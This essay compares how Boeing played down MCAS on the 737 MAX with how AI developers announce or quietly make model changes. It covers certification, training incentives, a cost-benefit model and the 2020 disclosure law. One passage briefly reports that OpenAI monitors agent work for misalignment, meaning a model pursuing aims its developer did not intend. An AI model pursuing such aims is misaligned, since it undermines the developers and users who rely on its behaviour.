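# Concealed and advertised novelty: disclosure incentives in aviation and AI

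## What a maker gains and loses by calling something new

When a company releases a new version of a product, it chooses which changes to announce, to whom, and in what words. For most goods this is a matter of marketing, but for an aircraft or an AI system it can also affect how closely a regulator examines the product and whether operators learn what they need to know about it. Here, novelty means a difference from the previous product that could matter to a user, operator or regulator, whatever the maker calls it.

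Aircraft makers and AI developers appear to handle novelty in opposite ways. In the 2010s Boeing fitted its 737 MAX airliner with MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that could push the nose down without a pilot's command, and described it as an addition to an old system. Two MAX aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. AI developers release new models several times a year and lead their announcements with what is new.

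The claim being tested is that incentives explain why an aircraft maker concealed what was new while AI developers advertise it. New automation could have brought the aircraft maker extra costs, so it had reason to play the automation down. New capabilities help sell AI models, so developers have reason to advertise them. But developers also have reason to play down changes in a model's behavior and in their own safety commitments.

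This claim about disclosure is narrower than the comparison in *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. The Center argued that Boeing and AI companies face similar pressure for profit, which leads to shortcuts on safety. That may well be right, but the claim about disclosure could still be wrong. Two companies under the same pressure for profit will describe their products differently if novelty costs one of them money and earns money for the other.

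### Approving an aircraft and training its pilots

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new design, a regulator has to find that the design meets airworthiness standards. In the US, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a design by issuing a type certificate. A maker that modifies an approved design can apply for an amended type certificate instead. According to the FAA's *Amended Type Certificate* (2007), this covers the modification and its effects on the original design. Boeing did this for the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967.

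The amended route is cheaper because the maker does not have to prove the whole aircraft again. Under what the industry calls the Changed Product Rule, the applicant evaluates only the change and its effect on the product. The FAA clarified this limit in 2012 by replacing "changed product" with "change and areas affected by the change", according to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013).

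A maker that presents an aircraft as a change to an old design can still be held to some modern standards. Under a rule the FAA adopted in 2000, a significant change must meet the latest standards as far as practicable. The FAA was responding to what the Department of Transportation described as a trend towards fewer completely new designs and more products with many changes to old ones. In July 2012 the FAA classified the 737 MAX as a significant change, so Boeing had to argue for exceptions. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), described one that Boeing won, from the requirement for a modern system to alert the crew to faults. Boeing staff wrote in an internal presentation that outright compliance would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and a significant training burden for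 airlines with other 737s. The FAA accepted that compliance was impractical.

The total amount of money at stake is harder to estimate. The Committee cited industry analyst Richard Aboulafia, who estimated in 2011 that developing an all-new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and a 737 with new engines about $3 billion. Those figures cover all development costs, so only part of the $7 billion difference comes from easier approval.

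Experts also disagree about whether amending an existing type certificate, the cheaper route, brings less scrutiny than applying for a new one. A committee that the Secretary of Transportation set up after the crashes asked a wide range of specialists, and reported that all of them thought a new certificate would not have brought closer scrutiny of the MAX. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the aircraft called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let the company avoid safety rules written since 1967. The FAA is still reviewing its rule on changed products. An advisory group of regulators and industry, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2026), has added to the 14 recommendations it made in December 2024.

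Calling an aircraft new can also increase the training its pilots need. To captain a large aircraft, a pilot needs a type rating, a permanent endorsement for that type. When a maker presents a variant, an FAA board compares it with an earlier model and sets the differences training, the minimum pilots need to switch between the two. The FAA's current guidance, *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), defines five levels of this training. At Level A, pilots teach themselves from revised manual pages or a bulletin. Level B requires aided instruction, such as a lecture or a computer course. Level C requires a device for practising with a particular system, and Level D requires one that reproduces flight manoeuvres in real time. Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Variants under one type certificate share a type rating if they need training no higher than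 Level D, while Level E can lead to a separate rating.

The difference that requires the most training sets the minimum training level for the whole aircraft. A variant with forty trivial changes and one that needs Level D is a Level D variant, so a single feature can add a great deal of training or none. Boeing aimed for Level B or less when it designed the MAX. Its chief project engineer wrote in May 2013 of keeping the training to 16 hours. At Level B, an airline could move its existing 737 pilots to the MAX without booking a simulator.

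### What an AI developer publishes

An AI developer needs no type certificate, and outsiders learn most of what they know about a new model from documents that the developer writes. The launch post announces the model and its capabilities. The system card, which some developers call a model card, describes tests, risks and safeguards, and is usually published on the day of release. Anthropic's reference page *Claude Fable 5* lists a document on "safety evaluations and deployment decisions" alongside the price list and the prompting guide. Release notes list changes by date. OpenAI keeps one set for ChatGPT and another for its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models.

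The fourth kind of document, the safety framework, is a standing policy that applies across releases. It sets out how the developer tests for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a set threshold. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of the twelve developers that have published a framework, found that when they revise it, they leave weakened commitments unannounced more often than strengthened ones. This gives some support to the second half of the claim.

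A customer may not be able to tell from a model's name whether the model has changed. An alias is a stable name that the developer can point at successive snapshots, or fixed versions, of a model, so software that calls the alias gets the new version without its owner doing anything. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to one alias, chat-latest, in June, August, October and November 2026. The last three entries are almost word for word the same. In each, OpenAI recommends other models for production use and links to a further page, but lists no particular change in behaviour.

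The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases would move to the newest snapshot, typically within a week of its release, and advised customers to use fixed versions in production. The two kinds of name can look alike because Anthropic dropped dates from its snapshot names with the 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot.

What users see can change even when the model snapshot stays the same. Anthropic warns in *Model IDs and versioning* that it can change the software around a model, including the safety classifiers and the router that directs requests, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour. A behaviour change is a change in how a deployed system responds, whether it comes from the model or from the software and instructions around it. *Silent Updates* (2026) calls such a change a silent update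 when it materially affects what users see and the developer does not disclose it publicly.

### A simple model of the choice

The following model is a simplification made for this reference, and it covers one change to a product. Let *b* be the extra value that buyers place on the change if the maker announces it, and *t* the cost of the training, review and delay that the announcement triggers. If the maker says nothing, let *p* be the chance that someone discovers the omission and *L* the maker's resulting loss.

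Announcing is worth *b* − *t*. Silence is worth −*pL*. Announcing therefore pays when

*b* + *pL* > *t*.

In an invented example, an AI developer gives its model the ability to book travel. Announcing this would bring in $4 million in extra sales and cost $1 million in documentation and customer support. If the developer kept quiet, it would face a 20% chance of discovery, which would lose it $10 million, so *pL* is $2 million. The left side is $6 million and the right side is $1 million, so the developer announces.

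Suppose a law requires a legal review of every new capability a developer announces, which adds 6 in fees and delay and raises *t* to 7. The developer now loses 3 by announcing the feature and has an expected loss of 2 if it stays silent, so it ships the feature without mentioning it. (It might also drop the feature, an option the inequality leaves out.) The feature is no more dangerous than before, and customers want it just as much.

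Two changes would lead the developer to announce the feature again. The first is better detection, which is enough with these numbers once *p* passes 30%. The second is to require a review of the feature whether or not the developer announces it. The developer then pays the 6 either way, so the cost no longer affects its decision to announce, and *t* returns to 1.

On paper, the FAA's rules already apply to a change whatever the applicant calls it. But the regulator relies on the applicant's account of the aircraft to decide what to examine closely, so the amount of scrutiny a change receives still depends partly on how the applicant describes it.

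*b* can be zero or negative. Suppose the developer makes its model refuse more requests, and announcing the change would lose it 1 in sales. Even if *t* is zero, the developer will announce the change only if *pL* exceeds 1, so it can gain from silence even without a regulator. On this account, aircraft makers stay silent about a new flight-control function because *t* is large, while AI developers stay silent about a stricter filter or a weaker safety commitment because *b* is zero or negative. Cheaper reviews would encourage disclosure in the first case but do almost nothing in the second. But law can give an AI announcement a large *t* too, as may happen under California's SB 53, the law at issue in a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

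The model also explains some candour that the claim might not lead us to expect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* presents Fable 5 as the company's most capable widely released model, and also tells customers to plan for refusals by its safety classifiers, which their software has to handle. Customers would notice at once if their software broke, so *p* is close to 1 and Anthropic would gain nothing by staying silent. A slight shift in tone, or in how readily a model agrees with its user, breaks no software, and someone who sees only their own conversations may never be sure that it happened.

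The model treats disclosure as a yes-or-no choice, though a maker can name a feature and still describe it in a way that attracts little attention. It also counts only the maker's losses, not the harm to passengers or users. Even the maker's losses are hard to assign to *L*. The House Committee reported that the two crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by early 2020, but nobody can say how much of that Boeing would have lost from the same accidents after full disclosure.

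### One product, many choices

A maker weighs the gains and losses of calling something new separately for each change, so it can advertise some changes to a product and understate others. Boeing did both with the MAX. In an August 2011 press release, it promised the "most fuel efficient, most capable airplane" in its class. In May 2014, before a briefing for the FAA, its chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote to a colleague that they wanted to emphasise how similar the new aircraft's handling would be to the old one's. Better fuel economy was worth money to airlines and required nothing of their pilots, whereas different handling had no value to airlines and might have required more training.

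Boeing advertised the 737 MAX's similarity to the previous 737. In a July 2014 press release, it promised that pilots of the older plane would need no simulator course, two years before the FAA made its provisional decision on training. The contrast between aviation hiding novelty and AI selling it therefore has to be tested feature by feature, because it doesn't hold for whole products.

OpenAI's log entry for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026, shows a similar mixture. It opens with "our most capable model". Less prominently, in a list further down for customers switching models, OpenAI discloses that it now monitors agent work for signs of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and that these checks can stop a conversation for review.

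None of this shows what anyone intended. A maker with a strong incentive to stay silent may be silent for another reason, such as thinking the detail useless to the reader or not knowing about the change. OpenAI released two smaller models on 22 September 2026 and announced three days later that it had fixed a bug that degraded their understanding of images. It had not warned customers in the meantime, quite possibly because it had not yet found the bug.

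Intent is hard to establish even with a company's internal records. The Democratic staff who wrote the House Committee's report had 18 months and an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. They concluded that it was "difficult to know" whether Boeing had kept information about MCAS from pilots to deceive them or out of poor judgement. Boeing said that it had hidden nothing, and that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA and customers about the system and called it new.

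## MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX, described as an addition to an old system

The 737 MAX's main selling point was its new engines, which burned less fuel. They were larger than the engines on the previous model, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them in a different position. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), those two changes led Boeing to design MCAS to keep the aircraft's handling consistent with earlier 737s.

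### How MCAS worked

Pilots raise and lower an airliner's nose with two surfaces at the tail. The horizontal stabilizer is a small wing that can tilt as a whole. Pilots tilt it to trim the aircraft, so that it flies steadily without constant pressure on the control column. The elevator, a hinged panel along the stabilizer's rear edge, moves when the pilot pushes or pulls the column.

Earlier 737s already had software that moved the stabilizer automatically. According to the FAA's review of the MAX (2020), this speed trim system works in manual flight and responds when the aircraft drifts from its trimmed speed. MCAS was a function inside the speed trim system, but it responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

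On the aircraft that crashed, MCAS could act when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. The flight control computer used one of two angle-of-attack sensors, alternating between them from flight to flight. If the reading was too high, the computer tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down. The pilot could tilt it back with an electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. Five seconds later, if the reading was still too high, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

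A single faulty sensor could start this cycle and keep it going. Each command also moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position, so repeated commands could tilt it further than the pilots could counter with the elevator. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times in roughly the last six minutes. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, it activated four times.

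Boeing added MCAS to meet FAA requirements as well as to keep the handling familiar. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing first added MCAS mainly so that the MAX would meet the FAA's handling standards at high speed, which it might otherwise have failed. In a 2014 briefing, Boeing told Southwest Airlines that the MAX needed MCAS to comply with FAA requirements and that MCAS made it manoeuvre like the 737-800, an NG model.

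### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots do not normally meet, and to tilt the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX did not handle well close to a stall at lower speeds. Boeing extended MCAS to cover those conditions and raised the maximum tilt to 2.5 degrees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites Boeing engineering sheets from July 2015 and 30 March 2016 for the two figures, which confirm press reports of a fourfold increase.

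The increase also made the pilot's reaction time matter more. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, so a 0.6-degree command would last about two seconds and a 2.5-degree command about nine. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds, by which time the stabilizer would have moved a little over 1 degree. With the old limit, MCAS would have finished before the four seconds were up, however slowly the pilot reacted, but with the new limit a pilot who took nine seconds would face more than twice the movement Boeing had assumed.

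Boeing had evidence that some pilots would be slower to respond. In November 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing's engineers repeated the finding in internal documents until 2018, but the company never reported it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to. The two executives who ran the MAX programme told the House Committee that they had not known about it.

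Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint review, described MCAS's change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system" and asked whether poor communication had kept people from dealing with the consequences. Boeing's description of MCAS was almost three years old when the change was made.

### One name inside Boeing, another description outside

Boeing staff worried about MCAS and pilot training before they discussed what to call the system. In the email of 4 May 2013 that gave the target of 16 hours' training, the chief project engineer listed the threats to that target, including an autopilot change that MCAS had made necessary.

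On 21 May an entry about the name MCAS was added to Boeing's compliance-tracking database. It begins, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", and attributes that cost to changed manuals, training and maintenance manuals. The recommended action was to look into dropping the name and covering the function under "revised speed trim", which would have saved money without changing the software.

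The staff who met to discuss the entry chose a less drastic option. In an email of 7 June summarising the minutes, one of them warned that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They would keep using the acronym inside the company but describe MCAS externally "as an addition to Speed Trim". They also agreed to make a presentation to the European regulator match that description.

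Before acting on the plan, they took it to an authorized representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work for the FAA. The representative is supposed to serve the FAA and the flying public and to disregard Boeing's commercial interests, and agreed. According to the email, Boeing could now keep the name "while not driving additional work due to training impacts" or longer maintenance manuals.

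Boeing treated MCAS as part of speed trim in the cockpit as well. A design memo of November 2012 included a warning light to tell pilots that MCAS had failed. Boeing later dropped the light, and its chief engineer for airliners told Congress that the existing light for speed trim failures did the same job. An employee who summarised a meeting in May 2014 had noted that an MCAS failure would count as major without a warning but minor with one. The employee wrote that sharing the speed trim light was an option, but cautioned that "the speed trim system is not all that reliable".

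The House Committee acknowledged that no senior officials attended the 2013 meeting and that one could perhaps dismiss the plan if it stood alone. Even so, the minutes are unusually direct evidence for the claim about incentives, because companies seldom record why they chose one description over another, and here the staff gave cost and scrutiny as their reasons at the time. The minutes do not establish whether the description changed what the FAA did.

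### Taking MCAS out of the pilots' documents

At eight in the morning on 30 March 2016, the two heads of the MAX programme approved the stronger MCAS. At 11:16 the same morning, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official asking permission to remove MCAS from the crew operations manual and training material, and the official agreed. In the email, the pilot wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that pilots would not notice it, and that it operated "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope".

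The House Committee found no evidence that the chief technical pilot knew of the redesign when he wrote, although the timing looks bad. Both programme heads believed that someone should have told him, but neither was certain that anyone had. If nobody had, the description he gave the FAA was honest but out of date. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA official also agreed to the removal believing that MCAS was still as first designed, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*.

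In January 2017 the chief technical pilot asked the FAA to take MCAS out of another document too, the tables that list how the MAX differs from the NG for pilots changing over. Such tables help the FAA's board decide on differences training. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the removal from the draft manual had left the board not fully aware of MCAS and unable to assess training needs properly. (The Justice Department charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA group responsible for this work, and in 2022 a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of related charges.)

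Most MAX pilots therefore flew the aircraft without knowing MCAS existed. The unions at American Airlines and Southwest said their members learned of it only after the Lion Air crash. Southwest had known about MCAS since July 2014, when Boeing's technical pilots gave the airline a 75-page presentation with two slides on it. The slides described the weaker version of the system, which would push the nose down automatically when the angle of attack passed a trigger point. This information never reached the airline's pilots.

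On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a safety bulletin for pilots that did not mention MCAS. The next day the FAA ordered airlines to adopt a revised procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself, but its order did not name MCAS either. Boeing named MCAS in a message to airlines on 10 November, after several had asked for more information. In January 2019 Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manuals were still valid.

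Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress in October 2019 that the company wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, and no more detail than was useful. This argument has some merit, since pilots cannot memorise every software function and the procedure for a runaway stabilizer is much the same whatever is moving it. But Boeing's staff recorded a different reason in 2013, which was cost. The Indonesian investigators of the Lion Air crash also thought the name mattered in practice. They wrote that a crew that had never heard of MCAS might have mistaken it for the speed trim system, although MCAS moved the stabilizer faster.

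### What simulator training would have cost

Under its contract with Southwest, Boeing would owe the airline $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which the staff were trying to avoid. US lawmakers questioned Boeing about this clause in 2019. Southwest's first order, in December 2011, was for 150 aircraft, for which Boeing would owe $150 million. The reported total of up to $400 million implies about 400 aircraft, so it must include later orders or options.

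In the earlier model, a company gains by announcing a change when *b* + *pL* > *t*. For MCAS, *b* was about zero, since no airline would pay more for an aircraft that had it. The Southwest clause gives only part of *t*, because it covers one customer and leaves out the cost of longer certification and rewritten manuals. Boeing would have owed the full $400 million only if the FAA had required simulator training. If emphasising MCAS as new had raised the chance of that by 25 percentage points (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one), the expected cost from Southwest alone would have been $100 million.

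With *b* at zero, openness would have saved money only if *pL* exceeded $100 million. Staff who expected at most an awkward conversation with the FAA would have estimated it far lower. If they expected a 20% chance of a delay costing $200 million, *pL* would be $40 million, and silence would look $60 million cheaper.

If *L* is the full cost of the two crashes to Boeing, about $19 billion by early 2020, staying quiet has the higher expected cost once *p* passes about 0.5%. That threshold rises only to about 2% if emphasising MCAS had been certain to trigger the full $400 million. Using the full $19 billion overstates the case for openness, and nobody in 2013 was factoring in a crash. Boeing's employees were describing a function that could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees, in conditions they thought an airline pilot would hardly ever meet. The incentive to stay quiet was strong partly because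 they thought the function was so minor.

The Southwest clause shows how large the incentive was, but not that the people at the 2013 discussions were considering it, since the passages the House Committee quotes from the records do not mention Southwest. Other records leave little doubt that Boeing cared about the training goal. In February 2015 the chief technical pilot warned the programme's leaders that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because there were too few simulators. In September 2016 his team received a company award for helping to develop the Level B training. In December 2017 he boasted in a message that talking airlines out of simulators had saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

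Lion Air was among the airlines that wanted simulator training before flying the MAX, but Boeing talked it out of the idea, according to sources cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

The training goal affected the aircraft's design as well as how Boeing described it. Engineers considered adding synthetic airspeed, a backup that calculates the aircraft's speed from other instruments. Boeing left it out, partly because it might have led to a requirement for simulator training. An incentive against novelty can thus keep a safety improvement off an aircraft.

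MCAS was not the only system that threatened Boeing's goal of avoiding a simulator training requirement. In 2015 FAA staff thought that several other systems on the MAX would call for such training, but the agency required none, so it is hard to say whether a frank account of MCAS would have changed that decision. In January 2020, with the aircraft grounded, Boeing reversed its position and recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot.

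### Boeing's defence

In September 2020, one of Boeing's lawyers wrote to the House Committee denying that the company had hidden MCAS. The lawyer said Boeing had repeatedly disclosed the system by name and called it "new". He or she also said that Boeing had told regulators many times that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version in flight tests. About the 2013 meeting, the lawyer pointed out that the team had rejected the idea of dropping the name.

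The House Committee accepted that Boeing did not hide MCAS from regulators "or even some airlines", that some of the material Boeing gave the FAA described it as new, and that MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system. But it noted that the lawyer's account of the meeting was incomplete, because the team had kept the name and also recommended describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. Muilenburg still called it "an extension of the pre-existing Speed Trim function" in his written answers to Congress after the 2019 hearing.

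So the two sides disagree mainly about how much Boeing emphasized MCAS, and less about whether it mentioned it. Boeing named the feature and described it in terms that were accurate but made it sound routine, so "concealed" is too strong if it means that the FAA had never heard of MCAS. Such a description is harder to police than silence, because every statement in it can be true. When the FAA reviewed its own handling of MCAS after the Lion Air crash, it found gaps in what Boeing had provided, but its draft report listed no breach of the rules.

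### What the FAA did not know

The joint review concluded that the FAA's technical staff would not have learned some basic facts about MCAS from the certification documents, including which signals it used and how far it could move the stabilizer. Boeing also had not updated the certification plans to cover the low-speed version. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and the assumptions behind the analysis stayed in internal documents.

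MCAS was hard to understand partly because of how the certification documents were organized, which had little to do with how anyone chose to describe it. The MAX was an amended version of the NG, so many of its certification documents were revisions of NG documents, and the description of MCAS was scattered among several of them. An FAA engineer could have read one of these carefully and still not have understood MCAS.

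The Joint Authorities Technical Review panel thought that the FAA should have treated MCAS as novel because it differed in important ways from the only earlier MCAS, which Boeing had used on a refuelling tanker for the US Air Force. According to the House Committee, the tanker's version took data from at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation. It also had less power to push the nose down, and a pilot could switch it off by pulling back on the controls. Whether the 737 MAX's MCAS was new thus depended partly on what it was compared with, since it was on paper a modest change to the speed trim system but differed greatly from the tanker's version.

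A different label might have led the FAA to write an issue paper, a document in which the agency and the applicant settle how the rules apply to an unusual feature. The MAX had 88 issue papers, none specifically about MCAS. The joint review panel believed that staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have asked for one, because MCAS used the stabilizer to change how the control column felt and not to trim the aircraft. The panel also thought the paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. It wrote this after both crashes, knowing what to look for, so it may be a little overconfident. But its reasoning doesn't depend on hindsight alone, since issue papers are meant for the sort of unfamiliar use of a flight control that MCAS involved.

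Boeing's safety calculations also used the belief that MCAS would rarely act. Boeing had to show that a failure it classed as hazardous had a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. It put the chance of the aircraft being in the relevant part of its flight envelope at 1 in 1,000 and multiplied this by the chance of the system failing, so the system could meet the requirement with a failure probability as high as 1 in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this approach was not standard in the industry.

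The Transportation Department's inspector general compiled a timeline of the certification and reached similar conclusions about who knew what (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). The office found that Boeing's first briefings presented MCAS as a modification to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions. It wrote that MCAS was therefore not an area of emphasis for the FAA and did not receive a more detailed review. This is the closest the official reports come to finding that the description itself reduced scrutiny. Several FAA engineers told the office that they did not get a full picture of how MCAS worked until January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash.

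The following table combines the findings of the House Committee with those of the inspector general, as reported in The Columbian.

| Person or group | What they knew about MCAS |
|---|---|
| Boeing's chief project engineer | Approved the stronger version, but did not know that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly |
| FAA test pilots | Knew that Boeing had made MCAS stronger |
| FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment | Did not know of the increase when he recommended handing its approval to Boeing |
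| FAA official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual | Believed that it was still as first designed |
| Southwest Airlines | Had a description from 2014, before the increase |
| Most MAX pilots | Did not know that it existed until after the Lion Air crash |

The FAA's test pilots knew about the stronger MCAS, but the people at the agency who were judging its safety and setting the training did not. These gaps are hard to explain by Boeing's incentives alone. The inspector general blamed poor communication within the FAA as well as between the FAA and Boeing. The agency had also been delegating more of the work to Boeing, from 28 of 87 certification plans in late 2013 to all 91 by March 2017.

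The Department of Transportation OIG's later audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, which still led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Two of its 14 recommendations remain open, including one to update the Changed Product Rule to deal with new technology on old designs. Congress passed a law on the disclosure of safety-critical systems in December 2020, before the audit was published.

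Boeing's wording and the FAA's fragmented process probably made each other worse. Although a candid description might still have gone to the wrong office, people who know that a function is new and powerful are more likely to ask who else should hear about it. The 2013 plan made them less likely to ask.

### What Boeing advertised, and the Airbus A320

The fuel economy that Boeing advertised came partly from new engines and partly from redesigned winglets (the upturned wingtips). The Joint Authorities Technical Review lists both, along with MCAS, among the main design changes from the NG. Boeing needed MCAS because of the new engines, which were at the centre of its sales campaign.

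Aircraft makers do not always play down new automation. Airbus made fly-by-wire controls a selling point of the A320, which entered service in 1988 as the first airliner with a fully digital fly-by-wire system. In this system, computers turn the pilot's commands into electrical signals to the control surfaces and keep the aircraft within safe limits. This changed how pilots fly an aircraft much more than MCAS did.

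The model explains the difference without assuming that Airbus was more honest. The A320 had no earlier variant whose pilot qualification it needed to share, so its pilots would need a new type rating, and the aircraft its own type certificate, whatever Airbus said about the controls. Announcing fly-by-wire therefore added little to *t*, while *b* was positive because the system saved weight and offered protection against stalls.

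Once Airbus had an established aircraft of its own, it began to advertise similarity too. The A319 and A321, shorter and longer versions of the A320, were given the same cockpit so that pilots could fly all three on one type rating. In 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of the family with new engines, and advertised how much it had in common with the older aircraft. The A320neo prompted Boeing to launch the MAX.

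A single comparison between aircraft designed decades apart under different regulators can't prove that shared pilot qualifications explain the contrast. It does count against the simpler view that aviation companies hide novelty and AI companies advertise it. Boeing had reason to play down MCAS because it had promised that the MAX would count as a 737 for pilot qualification, and Airbus had made no such promise about the A320.

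## The 2020 US law on disclosing safety-critical aircraft systems

Boeing never told the FAA that one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, because no rule specifically required it to. Congress tried to close such gaps in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The disclosure duties, now in section 44704 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, cover any company that holds or seeks a type certificate for a transport category airplane, a class that includes airliners. They also apply to amended type certificates, so they would have applied to the MAX. Supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to an already certified aircraft, are exempt.

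### What the maker has to disclose

The disclosure requirement closest to the MAX case covers systems that act without a command from the crew. If such a system operates something needed to control the aircraft, or otherwise changes its flight path or airspeed, the manufacturer must give the FAA the system's design and operating details, its intended functions and the ways it can fail. The manufacturer must also disclose these details for the autopilot and autothrottle, along with the signals that show pilots which mode they are in.

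If an aircraft meets the FAA's handling standards only because software corrects its handling, the maker must also report the underlying fault in the aircraft.

The maker must also disclose any failure that it "anticipates or has concluded" would be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), a proposed rule to implement the Act, defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous failure might leave the pilots too overloaded to do their jobs reliably, seriously injure a few other people, or kill one of them. The maker must submit a system safety assessment for any system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, and for all the automatic systems above. The assessment analyses how the system could fail, how likely that is and what would follow.

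These duties continue after the first submission and after the FAA has certified the aircraft. The maker must report any new information, or any change in the design or analysis, that would "materially alter" its earlier submission. The FAA must set milestones during certification at which it checks whether a changed system has become novel or unusual.

Congress also told the FAA to revise its procedures for amended certificates so that an applicant starts by submitting a single document listing all the new systems and intended changes to existing systems that it knows of at that point.

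### A trigger based on what the system does

Some of the FAA's older procedures depend on novelty. The FAA calls a feature "novel or unusual" if it was not foreseen when the design standards were written, and then writes a special condition, which is a rule for that design. An applicant can make a special condition less likely by presenting the feature as an extension of a familiar one.

Under the 2020 Act, the duty to disclose a system depends mainly on the system's effect on the aircraft. In 2013, Boeing's staff considered dropping the name MCAS and covering the function under "revised speed trim". That would not have removed the duty, because speed trim also moves the stabilizer without a pilot's command. Presenting a new system as a change to an old one would not keep it out of the opening document either, since the applicant has to list both.

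A manufacturer's description could still influence the FAA when the agency decides at a milestone whether a system is novel, but by then the FAA should have enough detail to judge for itself.

The maker's own estimate of danger may matter more than the system's name. In its 2024 proposal, the FAA explained a "safety critical function" as one whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, and described the systems it meant to cover in similar terms. In 2014, a Boeing employee noted ratings of major and minor for an MCAS failure, both below that threshold. Boeing classed at least one MCAS failure as hazardous, so the system would still have qualified. But in a less clear case, a maker could try to avoid the duty to disclose by giving failures a lower rating. The Act leaves less room for this, because it sets no minimum severity for a system that changes the flight path, or for handling that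 software has to correct.

### MCAS under each duty

Congress left the deadlines to the FAA. The agency's 2024 proposal would require an applicant to submit its safety-critical information within a year of applying or six months before the date it wants its certificate, whichever comes first, and then to report any material change within three business days. Boeing had presumably applied by July 2012, when the FAA classified the MAX as a significant change. Under these rules, its first deadline would have fallen by the middle of 2013, about when its staff met to discuss how to describe MCAS.

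| Duty | Would it have caught MCAS? | When, under the FAA's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that act without a pilot's command | Yes, even at 0.6 degrees | By mid-2013 |
| Autopilot and autothrottle | Only indirectly, through an autopilot change that MCAS made necessary | By mid-2013 |
| Handling that needs software to meet the standards | Yes, and the FAA gives MCAS as an example | By mid-2013 |
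| Hazardous or catastrophic failures | Probably, because of the simulator test in November 2012 | By mid-2013 |
| System safety assessment | Yes | In preliminary form by mid-2013, with later updates |
| Material changes | Yes, the increase to 2.5 degrees | By 4 April 2016 |
| Description in pilots' manuals | Yes | No separate deadline |

The simulator test is the least certain of these. Boeing could have argued that it had not "concluded" anything from one pilot's slow reaction, since its formal analysis assumed a response within four seconds. The FAA's proposal would make that argument harder for aircraft already in service when the rule takes effect. Their makers would have to submit any safety-critical information that they know of and have not yet submitted. A company would count as knowing something if any current manager or any employee involved in certification knew it. Boeing's engineers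 knew of the test result, so under such a rule the company would have counted as knowing it, even though the heads of the MAX programme did not.

The duty to report changes would probably have made the most difference, because many people at the FAA knew only about the weaker version of MCAS. Boeing approved the stronger version on Wednesday 30 March 2016, so it would have had until the following Monday to report the change. The FAA proposed to treat a change as material if it could affect, among other things, an assumption about pilot training, and more than quadrupling how far MCAS could move the stabilizer surely qualifies. About three hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to agree to remove MCAS from the pilots' documents, so even a report made on time might have arrived too late to affect the first reply. But the official who agreed would have had almost a year before certification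 to reconsider.

The official would also have had to see the report. FAA test pilots knew about the stronger MCAS when he did not, and requiring Boeing to disclose information doesn't by itself ensure that it is shared within the FAA. Congress addressed this separately by requiring the FAA to convene a team of specialists for each application. The team must include certification engineers, staff from the service that oversees pilot training, and experts in flight controls and human factors (how people interact with machines). The FAA must respond in writing to each of the team's recommendations.

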